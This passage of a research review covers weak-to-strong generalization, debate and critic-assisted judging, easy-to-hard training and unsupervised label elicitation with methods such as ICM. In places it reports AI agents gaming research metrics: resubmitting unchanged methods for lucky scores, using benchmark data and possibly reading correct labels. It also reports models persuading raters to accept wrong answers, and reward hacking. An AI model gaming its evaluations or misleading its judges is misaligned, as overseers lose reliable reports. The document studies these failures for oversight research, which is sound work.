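Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, but does not explain how. Its examples are the shortcuts on mathematics and code, not the choice of lucky seeds, which could have raised scores on the chat task. Seed-picking is also harder to rule out, because trying several seeds is normal practice. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, although the transfer results make it unlikely that the whole improvement was an artefact.

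### Later studies and criticism

Anthropic released the code and data, but nobody appears to have independently replicated the results yet. According to *automated-w2s-research*, SourcePulse's summary of the code repository, one way of running the agents on a local machine may give them access to the correct labels, so anyone attempting a replication would need to prevent this.

The closest follow-up comes from an overlapping team. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This was a different task, with no weak supervisor, but the researchers changed the design in ways that would also have made the earlier study more convincing:

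- The agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions, and never saw the test questions.
- They had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. The overall score was a geometric mean, which fell to zero if the model failed to improve on any one of them.
- A separate benchmark, which the agents did not know about, tested whether the improvement carried over.
- Another model read the code for each method before it ran and rejected methods that used benchmark data.

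For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. But when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This fits the difficulties in the April study, where the agents developed their methods on a single task.

Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, and they excluded those runs. Some agents, for example, resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The researchers also acknowledge that their best result for each problem is biased upwards, because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

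In this study, starting the agents from ideas by experienced researchers did not improve their results. The specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance had not helped in April either. Assigned directions did help in April, but they were vague and mainly kept nine agents from trying the same things.

Success on this kind of task may depend a lot on having a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than the one in the April study. The agents had six days and $3,000 of API credit for each paper, and the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both submissions, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had drawn conclusions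 from small datasets and responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. The sample is small and the graders knew that agents had written the submissions, but GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems when tested on one of the questions.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute raise a broader objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They cite the April study as an example of agents improving a metric while people still have to judge whether the results generalise and whether the agents are exploiting the metric. They expect people to make systematic errors in some of these judgements. They also argue that if agents are trained to win human approval, the mistakes that remain will mostly be those reviewers are least likely to notice.

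## Is it better to improve the labels or to label only what people can judge?

The methods so far accept the weak labels and try to train a good model despite their errors. The software company could instead change the labels it collects. All of its reviewer's mistakes were on long programs, so it could leave those programs out of training, pay a specialist to check some of them, or give the reviewer a model that points out likely bugs.

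### Training on easy cases only

Leaving out the long programs removes every wrong label, but the trained model will still have to judge long programs. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this kind of easy-to-hard generalization on four sets of questions, covering school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general knowledge, and mathematical word problems.

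They measured hardness in seven ways. Six measure hardness for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how poorly other models predict the answer. In school science, for example, grades 3 to 5 counted as easy and grade 8 as hard. In the word problems, two or three steps counted as easy and six or more as hard. The measures correlated only weakly with one another, so a question that is hard by one measure may be easy by another.

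Their score, the supervision gap recovered (SGR), uses three accuracies, all on hard test questions:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

"Easy" and "hard" are the model's accuracies after it learns from easy or hard labelled examples, and "untrained" is its accuracy with no examples. If easy is 58%, hard is 60% and untrained is 50%, the SGR is 0.8. Unlike the PGR, the SGR does not count what the strong model could already do without training towards a method's score.

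With eight or ten labelled examples in its prompt, Llama-2-70B had an SGR between 0.7 and 1 on every human measure of hardness. On the school science and the high-school and college questions, easy examples worked as well as hard ones. Training on 160 examples gave similar results, except on the word problems, where easy examples did worse.

The comparison slightly favours easy data, because a model cannot learn much college physics from 160 hard questions either. The results show that easy examples elicit about as much as the same small number of hard ones, not that they could replace thousands of hard ones. This is still useful because hard labels usually cost more and are more often wrong. When Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, spending the budget on easy labels gave better accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Easy labels also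 did better on the high-school and college questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

Leaving out hard cases can also do harm. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn that heavily filtering weak labels can discard hard examples that the student needs.

### A reward model trained on easy mathematics

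A model that can't yet solve a hard problem may still recognise a good solution to it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, applied this idea to competition mathematics problems rated 1 to 5 for difficulty. They trained one model to write solutions and a reward model to score each step, using only problems from levels 1 to 3. They then used the reward model on problems of every level.

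One way to use the reward model is a weighted vote. Suppose the model writes 13 solutions to a problem. Nine give the answer 12, and the reward model scores each of them 0.1. The other four give the answer 15, and each scores 0.6. A majority vote would choose 12, but the weighted vote chooses 15, by 2.4 to 0.9.

Using a weighted vote over 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a test covering all five levels. A simple majority vote over 256 solutions from a model of the same size, trained on easy problems, reached at most 46.0%. The weighted vote's advantage was larger on the harder problems.

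Sun and colleagues also used the reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. They trained it on questions from all levels but used correct answers only for the easy ones. They did this with two sources of example solutions.

| Training, with answers to easy problems only | Levels 1–3, % correct | Levels 4–5, % correct | All levels, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's solutions | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
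| The same, then reinforcement learning | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| ChatGPT's solutions | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

Most of the improvement behind the 34.0% figure, one of the paper's headline results, came from easy problems. Based on the percentages, the test contained about 262 hard problems, so reinforcement learning added roughly seven correct answers on them in one case and three in the other. Each hard score has a standard error of about two points, so these gains could be noise.

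The reward model therefore seems to have been more useful for choosing among solutions than for training the model to write better ones. The same was true of code, which is closer to the company's problem. A reward model trained only on introductory exercises picked the best of 16 programs by Code Llama 34B. This raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 6.0% to 10.7%, and of competition problems from 1% to 3%. Here too, the method works only if the model writing the programs can already produce a correct one occasionally.

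### Hard for a student and beyond any human

The hard questions in these experiments have known answers, and people have written a lot about how to reach them. A model that had learned to predict an eighth-grader's answers would have failed the college questions in Hase and colleagues' tests, so the easy examples evidently did not teach the models to do that. But a model that had learned to predict textbook answers would have done well. Predicting textbook answers differs from answering correctly only on questions that people get wrong or have not answered, and Hase and colleagues say their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions. They also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

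The size of the difficulty gap also matters. Llama-2-70B's SGR on college questions was 0.74 after it saw eighth-grade examples and 0.57 after it saw third-grade ones. Even third-grade science helps, which is impressive, but if generalization weakens over about ten years of schooling, it could weaken further between the hardest question an expert can answer and one that no expert can.

Labels on easy cases can show the model what counts as correct, but they can't give it an ability that only hard cases need. A long program may fail because two distant parts interfere with each other, and short programs might contain no example of this. A model trained on short programs could then learn exactly what the company wants and still miss the bug.

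Later tests have had mixed results. In a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues, probes trained on simple statements also worked on harder multiple-choice questions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites that result, but no easy-to-hard technique was reliable in its own stress tests. None of these tests used questions beyond every expert.

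### Dividing a budget between good and poor labels

If easy cases are not enough, the company will need some labels for hard ones. It could buy a few good labels from a specialist or many poor ones from the reviewer. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice on yes-or-no language tasks in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. Their good labels were the ground truth, priced at a hypothetical $1 each, and their weak labels came from Qwen1.5 0.5B, usually priced at $0.10 each. They used these labels to train Llama 3 8B.

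They trained the student on the weak labels first and then on the good ones. The weak labels move the student in roughly the right direction, but each additional one helps less. At some point, spending a dollar on one good label helps more than spending it on ten weak ones. Training on the good labels last also corrects some of the errors the student learned from the weak ones. All of their two-stage methods used this order, so they did not compare it with the reverse.

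The table shows the best accuracy found for each budget. In the third column, each question came with two weakly labelled examples to make the task more salient to the model.

| Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Best share of labels that are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
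| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes, depending on the labelling budget. With a small budget, it is better to buy many weak labels, because the student can't learn the task from the few good labels the budget would cover. They call this regime quantity-dominant. With a large budget, the regime is quality-dominant, because there is enough money for good labels to make weak ones unnecessary. With a budget in between, the regime is mixed, and using both kinds of label is better than using either alone.

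Suppose the budget is $257. It could buy 257 good labels or 2,570 weak ones. If 90% of the labels are weak, the average price of a label is

$$0.9 \times \$0.10 + 0.1 \times \$1 = \$0.19,$$

so the budget buys about 1,350 labels. About 1,215 of these are weak and cost $122, and 135 are good and cost $135. Most of the labels are weak, but slightly more than half of the money goes on good ones. This split is approximate because the 90% is a rounded figure. If the true share were 85% or 95%, good labels would take about 64% or 34% of the money.

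The company would also have to decide which programs the specialist should check. The reviewer's 60 mistakes are 6% of her 1,000 marks, so 135 programs chosen at random would include only about eight that she had marked wrongly. If the specialist instead checked 135 of the 200 long programs, they would include about 40 that she had marked wrongly.

Mallen and Belrose also tried buying good labels for the questions the student was least certain about after the first stage. At $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a gain close to the noise level. This method might work badly for the company, because a student that had learned the reviewer's blind spot would be confident about the programs that most needed checking.

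Larger models seem to need fewer good labels. On MMLU's exam questions, 256 or even 1,024 good labels did not reliably elicit what Llama 3 8B knew, but the same numbers elicited most of what Llama 3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten good labels, although OpenAI's training may have made its ability on these questions unusually easy to elicit. If this trend continues, a company with a very capable model might be able to afford all the good labels it needs, as long as someone can give them.

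### Why a critic could help the reviewer

The company could also improve the reviewer's own marks. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 is right. The reviewer may not find a bug in a long program, but if a model's critique includes the claim that the program crashes on an empty list, she can test that by running it on one. This helps more with rejecting bad programs than with approving good ones, since no single input can show that a program has no bugs.

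In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the models solved 60% to 74% of problems by themselves and judged answers correctly 76% to 91% of the time. The gap is real but modest, because a judge that approved every answer from such a model would already be right about 60% to 74% of the time.

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them, in the hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with debaters who could read the passage the questions were about and judges who could not. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with the debate and 60% without it. Language model judges did so 76% of the time with the debate and 48% without it.

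Much of this benefit may have come from the debaters quoting a passage that the judges couldn't see. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage is smaller when judges can read the passage, and they cite two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues in which short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. The company's reviewer can already see the whole program, so she needs help checking it rather than access to it.

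### Debate before weak-to-strong training

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) combines help for the labeller with training on weak labels. The weak model was Qwen-7B and the strong one Qwen-14B. The method has four steps:

1. Two copies of the strong model debate whether an answer is right, for three turns.
2. The weak model trains on ground truth with the debate attached to each question.
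3. Four weak models, each trained with a different set of debates, label new questions, and the average of their predictions becomes the weak label.
4. The strong model trains on these labels.

In an earlier paper, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), the weak model read only the final arguments and then labelled the question.

| Accuracy, % | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
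|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| Student, ordinary weak labels | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 |
| Student, labels from one weak model with debates | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Student, labels from four weak models with debates | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 |

The full method raised PGR from 0.44 to 0.76 on SciQ, from 0.51 to 0.69 on BoolQ and from 0.30 to 0.57 on CosmosQA. The gaps are only two to four points wide, so accuracy rose by about one point or less. With a single weak model, debate added just 0.2 points. Most of the benefit came from averaging four models that had read different debates, and the ordinary students had no comparable group of supervisors. PGR was 0.70 on a fourth dataset, of human preferences between replies, but this means very little because every accuracy on it was between 48.8% and 50.8%, and guessing gives 50%.

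### When a critic changes the verdict

Elasky and colleagues used more recent models and a simpler design. A strong model wrote a solution, and another copy of the same model, acting as critic, argued that the solution was right or wrong, whichever it believed. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also gave verdicts when the strong model argued for its own solution without a critic.

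The scores are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything gets a low score. The last column shows how often judges that reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Strong model, judge and task | Change in judge's score with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|
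| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B, programs | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, grid puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, grid puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B, programs | +1.4 points, not significant | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B, programs | −0.2 points, not significant | 67%, 53% |

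In the three pairs where the critic helped, the share of faulty solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving faulty solutions is the error that matters most in training, because it rewards bad work. A single critique produced nearly all the improvement, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge often summarised what the critic had said instead of checking it. The two problems occurred together, so five pairs are too few to tell which mattered more.

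Where the critic helped, the judge's accuracy was within three points of the critic's, so taking the critic's verdict directly would have worked almost as well. A judge is useful mainly when the critic might be dishonest, but these critics had no incentive to mislead.

The most recent result comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), which used the judge's verdicts to train the debaters. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts stayed accurate longest when it saw an answer, a critique and a reply to the critique, followed by an answer and a critique, and then an answer alone. Accuracy on validation problems followed the same order. In preliminary experiments with a normal judge, the reply gave no advantage. These results fit the idea that debate would most help people who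 are much weaker than the model, though the researchers call the evidence tentative.

### Persuasive assistants

A model that can explain an error convincingly may also be able to argue well for a wrong answer. In Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiments, training a model to win approval made raters accept more of its wrong answers. The participants in Bowman and colleagues' study became overconfident when a model helped them. A critic can also invent faults, and a reviewer who doesn't check them will reject good programs.

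Supporters of debate reply that an opponent has a reason to expose the deception. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) provides some evidence for this. Language-model judges answered questions about long texts more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win debates. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve the judges' accuracy.

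The reply works only if the opponent can find the flaw and show it to the judge. Two copies of one model may overlook the same bug, and some wrong arguments are too long or intricate for the judge to follow even after the opponent points to the mistake. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier work in which larger models became better critics but produced outputs that were harder to criticise. More capable models might therefore help or hurt the reviewer.

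### What should decide the company's choice

Marks on short programs are enough if long programs mostly fail in the same ways as short ones, such as mishandling empty input. The company could get some evidence on this by training the model on its shortest programs and testing it on medium-length ones, which the reviewer can still check if she takes her time. If accuracy falls steadily as the programs get longer, the company should not rely on the short ones alone.

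If a company needs labels for long programs, the number it buys from a specialist will depend on the price. At $2,000 per program, 135 thorough checks would cost $270,000, which a company training a valuable model might well pay. But no amount of money would get it good labels for work that every specialist would misjudge.

Using a critic makes most sense when the reviewer can recognise an error once someone points it out. For example, she can confirm in seconds that a program crashes on a particular input. If the criticism is that the design will cause trouble in five years, she has no quick way to check it, and her label will depend on how far she trusts the critic.

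## Can a model be trained on labels it makes itself?

The software company's remaining option is to have the model label the programs itself, without the reviewer's marks. This is unsupervised elicitation, in which no labels come from outside the model. A model can't learn anything from its own labels that it did not already represent, but it may represent something and still answer badly, for instance because the prompt leaves the task unclear. Training on its own labels could then help, provided there is a way to distinguish a good set of labels from a bad one without using the correct answers.

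The main procedures all rely on some form of consistency. Consistency alone cannot distinguish a set of correct answers from the same set with every answer reversed, so each procedure also needs a way to tell which set is correct.

### Looking for truth in a model's activations

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which the automated researchers' 0.93 method later used. It ignores the model's answers and looks for a direction in the model's activations that behaves as truth should:

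1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations at the end of each statement.
3. Subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, and do the same for "no". Without this step, the clearest difference between the two statements would be their last word, not which of them is true.
4. Train a probe to turn the activations into a probability that the statement is true.

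Let $p_+$ be the probe's probability for the "yes" statement and $p_-$ its probability for the "no" statement. Training minimises the average over all questions of

$$\bigl(p_+ - (1 - p_-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2.$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises it unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. The confidence loss is not enough alone, because a probe could make it zero by giving every statement a probability of 0. If $p_+ = 0.9$ and $p_- = 0.2$, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give a total loss of 0.25, and two of 0 give a total loss of 1.

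If $p_+ = 0.2$ and $p_- = 0.9$, the loss is again 0.05, so the loss does not determine which end of the probe's direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and reported the higher accuracy, which uses a little ground truth. Under this rule, random guesses on 400 questions would average about 52%.

They also suggest a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" in opposite groups. If one is true and the other false, the statement "cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" must be false, so the group the probe puts it in is the false one. This requires a model that can judge combined statements, and they offer it only as a solution in principle.

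On ten datasets, the probes trained by contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for prompting the same models and 83.7% for probes trained on ground truth. The method therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between prompting and the ground-truth probes. These averages cover five models and exclude a sixth, T0, which had already trained on nine of the ten datasets.

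Truth seemed fairly salient in these models. The method sometimes worked with a single pair of statements, and a probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets. Simply taking the direction in which the paired activations differed most gave 70.1%.

The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9% when it answered directly, but the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Starting the prompts with correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so the prefix may have confused UnifiedQA rather than led it to say things it represented as false.

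All of these models are now old. A more basic problem is that other features can satisfy the same loss, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) show in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*.

### Labels that predict one another

The 2025 study by Wen and colleagues that included the poems about the sun also proposed a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). ICM scores a whole set of labels by how well they fit together, using the model's predictions instead of a probe. Let $D$ be a set of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The mutual predictability of the labels is

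$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}).$$

Each term is calculated from the probability the model gives to $y_i$ when its prompt contains all the other examples and their labels. The sum is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model recognises.

Mutual predictability has an easy loophole. If every label is "true", each one is very predictable from the rest. ICM therefore also counts contradictions, $I(D)$, and gives the labels the score

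$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight on predictability. The rules for contradictions are simple. Two solutions to a mathematics problem that give different answers can't both be correct, for example, and two replies can't each be better than the other. The software company could use the rule that two programs for the same task can't both be correct if they give different outputs, as long as the task has only one right output.

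Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements, which amount to these:

1. Lying is less harmful than honesty.
2. Honesty is less harmful than lying.
3. Cheating on a program's tests is less harmful than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is less harmful than cheating on a program's tests.

Only one of statements 1 and 2 can be true, and only one of statements 3 and 4. This leaves four sets of labels without contradictions. The table shows three of these sets, plus the one in which every label is "true". The probabilities are invented, the logarithms are natural and $\alpha$ is 50. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

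| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | 50 × mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.80 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.98 | −4.0 | 4 | −8.0 |

The labels in the third row do badly because no familiar idea of harm would count honesty as less harmful than lying but cheating as less harmful than honest work. The labels in the second row, which reverse every correct label, also follow a pattern, but the model finds them less likely because it has learned what "true" and "harmful" usually mean. Contrast-consistent search cannot choose between a probe's two directions because they have no such meanings attached.

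With these numbers, the contradictory labels in the last row get the highest score, because a penalty of 4 is small when $\alpha$ is 50. In practice, too, the researchers found that maximising the score left many contradictions in the labels, so their search also repairs them directly.

### How the search works

Even 1,000 examples with two possible labels each have $2^{1000}$ possible sets of labels, far too many to try. ICM builds up one set gradually:

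1. Choose eight examples, give them random labels, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example. It may already have a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes. Unlabelled examples that could contradict an existing label are 100 times more likely to come up.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable, given all the other current labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the two examples involved, and keep the one with the highest score.
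5. Keep the new set of labels if its score is higher than before. If the score has changed by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep the new set with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, and otherwise go back to the old one.
6. Return to step 2.

$T$ is a temperature, which starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. At step $n$ it is

$$T = \frac{10}{1 + 0.99 \log n},$$

with a minimum of 0.01. A change that lowers the score by 10 has a 37% chance of acceptance at the first step, but only about a 0.04% chance at the thousandth. Early on, the search can therefore accept a worse set of labels and escape from a bad start.

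The repair comes before the decision in step 5 because a correct new label may contradict an older, wrong one. Without the repair, the search might reject the correct label.

The search often got stuck with a poor set of labels when it started with random labels on every example or with the model's own unaided predictions. Starting with no labels gave the model too little context to understand the task. Starting with eight random labels worked well, and on TruthfulQA, starting with eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately. The search usually needed two to four steps per example. The researchers then either fine-tuned the model on the finished labels or used them as examples in its prompt.

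### Results on three benchmarks

The researchers tested ICM with two pretrained Llama 3.1 models, one with 8 billion parameters for mathematics and one with 70 billion for the other tasks. The tasks were to judge solutions to GSM8K's school mathematics problems, judge answers to TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, and choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies from the Alpaca dataset. The table shows the models' accuracy after fine-tuning on labels from different sources. The last column gives the accuracy of a probe trained by contrast-consistent search, using the best layer and direction.

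| Task | ICM's labels | Ground truth | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA answers | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca replies | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |

ICM's labels were almost as useful as the ground truth on the first two tasks, and better than human labels on Alpaca. The Alpaca result is less certain. With 933 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, though part of this cancels in the comparison because both models answered the same questions. Each human training label came from one person, while the test answers were majority votes of four people. Training on labels from several people per example might have given an accuracy above 65.5%.

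The model did not need perfect labels, but the kind of error mattered. When correct labels were randomly flipped until they were only as accurate as ICM's, they worked substantially worse than ICM's as examples in the prompt. A student can usually correct random errors more easily than systematic ones, but ICM's errors are mostly ones the model would have made anyway, so learning from them probably does it little harm. Random errors may make it harder for the model to work out what the task is.

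The TruthfulQA result needs more caution because the consistency rule for this dataset used the ground truth, as *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if both were correct or both were incorrect. If one answer was obviously wrong, the rule could therefore lead the model to the right label for less obvious ones. This leak probably does not explain most of the result, because ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without the rule. On Alpaca, the consistency rule was essential, because without it the search nearly always ended with the same label on every example.

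### A task where the model is better than its annotators

ICM could match the ground truth on these benchmarks without being more accurate than people. Author-gender prediction, the blog-post task described at the start, tests more directly whether it can do better than they do. The annotators were 60% accurate, and the model had to beat that without correct labels.

The model reached 79.7% with ICM's labels, 80.5% with the ground truth and 77.0% with labels from GPT-4o. The model's own labels therefore led to nearly the same accuracy as correct labels, about 20 points higher than the annotators' accuracy.

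The estimate of the annotators' accuracy comes from only 100 test items. Counting one judgement per item, its standard error is about 5 points, so the true figure could easily be 55% or 65%. The model would still be clearly more accurate. But the annotators were five freelancers with no special training, and researchers who study writing style might well score higher.

It is less clear how much eliciting the model needed. Wen and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 65% without any training or examples, but Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% from the same kind of model, possibly because of a better prompt. With correct examples in the prompt, Shrivastava and colleagues measured 78%, slightly lower than Wen and colleagues' result. On Shrivastava and colleagues' figures, an elicitation method could add only about 3 points, instead of the 15 on Wen and colleagues' figures, and the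 model was already far more accurate than the annotators without training or examples.

The task also suits unsupervised elicitation unusually well because nobody has to explain to the model what it means for a man to have written a text.

### An assistant trained on an unsupervised reward model

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a general assistant from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The examples were too long to fit in one prompt together, so they used a variant that replaces prompting with fine-tuning:

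1. The model labels all the examples. Wherever labels contradict each other, the most confident one stands and the others change to fit it.
2. The researchers split the examples into several groups, keeping any that could contradict each other in the same group.
3. For each group, they train a copy of the model on the labels of all the other groups, and have it relabel the group and repair contradictions as before.
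4. They combine the new labels, train the model on them, and repeat from step 2.

Each label therefore comes from a model that has learned from the other groups' labels, which approximates mutual predictability at a much lower cost.

The researchers had the model label 5,000 pairs of outputs, each presented with the statement that one output was more helpful, harmless and honest than the other. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning for 250,000 episodes on mathematics, code and instruction-following. For comparison, they trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

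The two assistants were about equally good on average. The unsupervised one was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code, and it improved about 2.5 times as fast on chat. The scores came from another reward model, which Anthropic had used for Claude 4 Opus, rather than from people or an answer key. If that reward model overrates some kinds of answer, an assistant could score well by producing them, so the result is weaker evidence than the accuracies on GSM8K.

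Direct tests of the reward models were less favourable. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the reply known to be better, the unsupervised reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 79%. This was about 6% better than a model trained on 512 human labels, but worse than one trained on 5,000. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the unsupervised reward model slightly outperformed even one trained on 5,000 human labels.

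The stronger model gained more from good human labels, contrary to what one might hope. Much of its advantage came from two difficult parts of the benchmark, where most of the reward models were close to chance but Claude 4 Sonnet with 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to do better once models are superhuman at the task. That is plausible, since human labels would then be less accurate, but these experiments do not show it.

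People still chose the outputs and wrote the statement about helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The researchers say people would also have to check whether the model interprets such a statement as intended.

### Similar labels at a lower cost

ICM takes a lot of compute because scoring a set of $n$ labels requires running the model on all $n$ examples. If the set grows by one label at a time, labelling everything takes at least about $n^2/2$ runs, or roughly 33,000 for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four powerful graphics processors.

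They therefore tested which parts of ICM were necessary. The most useful were enforcing consistency and bootstrapping, which here means reusing the model's own predictions as examples in its next prompt. Bootstrapping works as follows:

1. Have the model label a random set of examples with no help.
2. Put eight of these examples into a prompt with the model's labels, half of them true and half false, and have it label a new set.
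3. Repeat with the new labels, using more examples in each prompt, such as 32 or 128.

Labelling 1,000 examples this way took about 40 minutes with 128 examples in each prompt and a few minutes with 32. When the researchers also removed contradictions after each round, they closed 83% to 100% of the gap between unaided prompting and prompting with many correct examples. Fine-tuning on such labels closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap.

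Even random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap for prompting. On Alpaca, one example with a random label came within a point of prompting with correct labels, presumably because the example shows the task and the answer format. Random labels helped less on GSM8K, where accuracy reached only about 61%, compared with about 68% for correct labels. On author gender, random labels made the model less accurate than no examples, but one round of bootstrapping matched the accuracy of correct labels.

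These results make ICM's success look less remarkable, because much simpler methods came close to the ground truth on the same datasets. They also support ICM's main claim, that the model hardly needed outside labels on them. This support matters because Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM itself. When they ran the published code with the same settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and on author gender it peaked at about 65%. They know of other researchers who had similar problems. One of ICM's authors had replicated the original findings with separate code on a different model, so the method evidently can work, but it seems fragile.

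The simple methods also have a clear limit. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly 10 points. Training on the model's own labels mostly brought no further improvement, and accuracy sometimes fell to near chance. This makes sense, because 30,000 correct labels can teach a model something new. The datasets were also favourable, with balanced labels and clear answers, and Canavan and colleagues found that such methods do much worse on less favourable ones.

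### Could the models have memorised the answers?

GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca are all public, so Llama may have seen their answers in pretraining. ICM might then be helping the model to remember answers, not to judge them. Wen and colleagues cannot check this, because they don't have Llama's pretraining data, but they give four reasons to be less worried:

- Without training or examples, the Llama models were at or not far above chance, with accuracies of 48% on GSM8K, 50% on Alpaca and 60% on TruthfulQA.
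- The researchers changed GSM8K and TruthfulQA into true-or-false tasks, so the questions did not appear in their original form.
- Most of the experiments used Llama models, which show less sign of leaked benchmark data than Qwen models.
- The data for training the Claude assistant was not in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining data.

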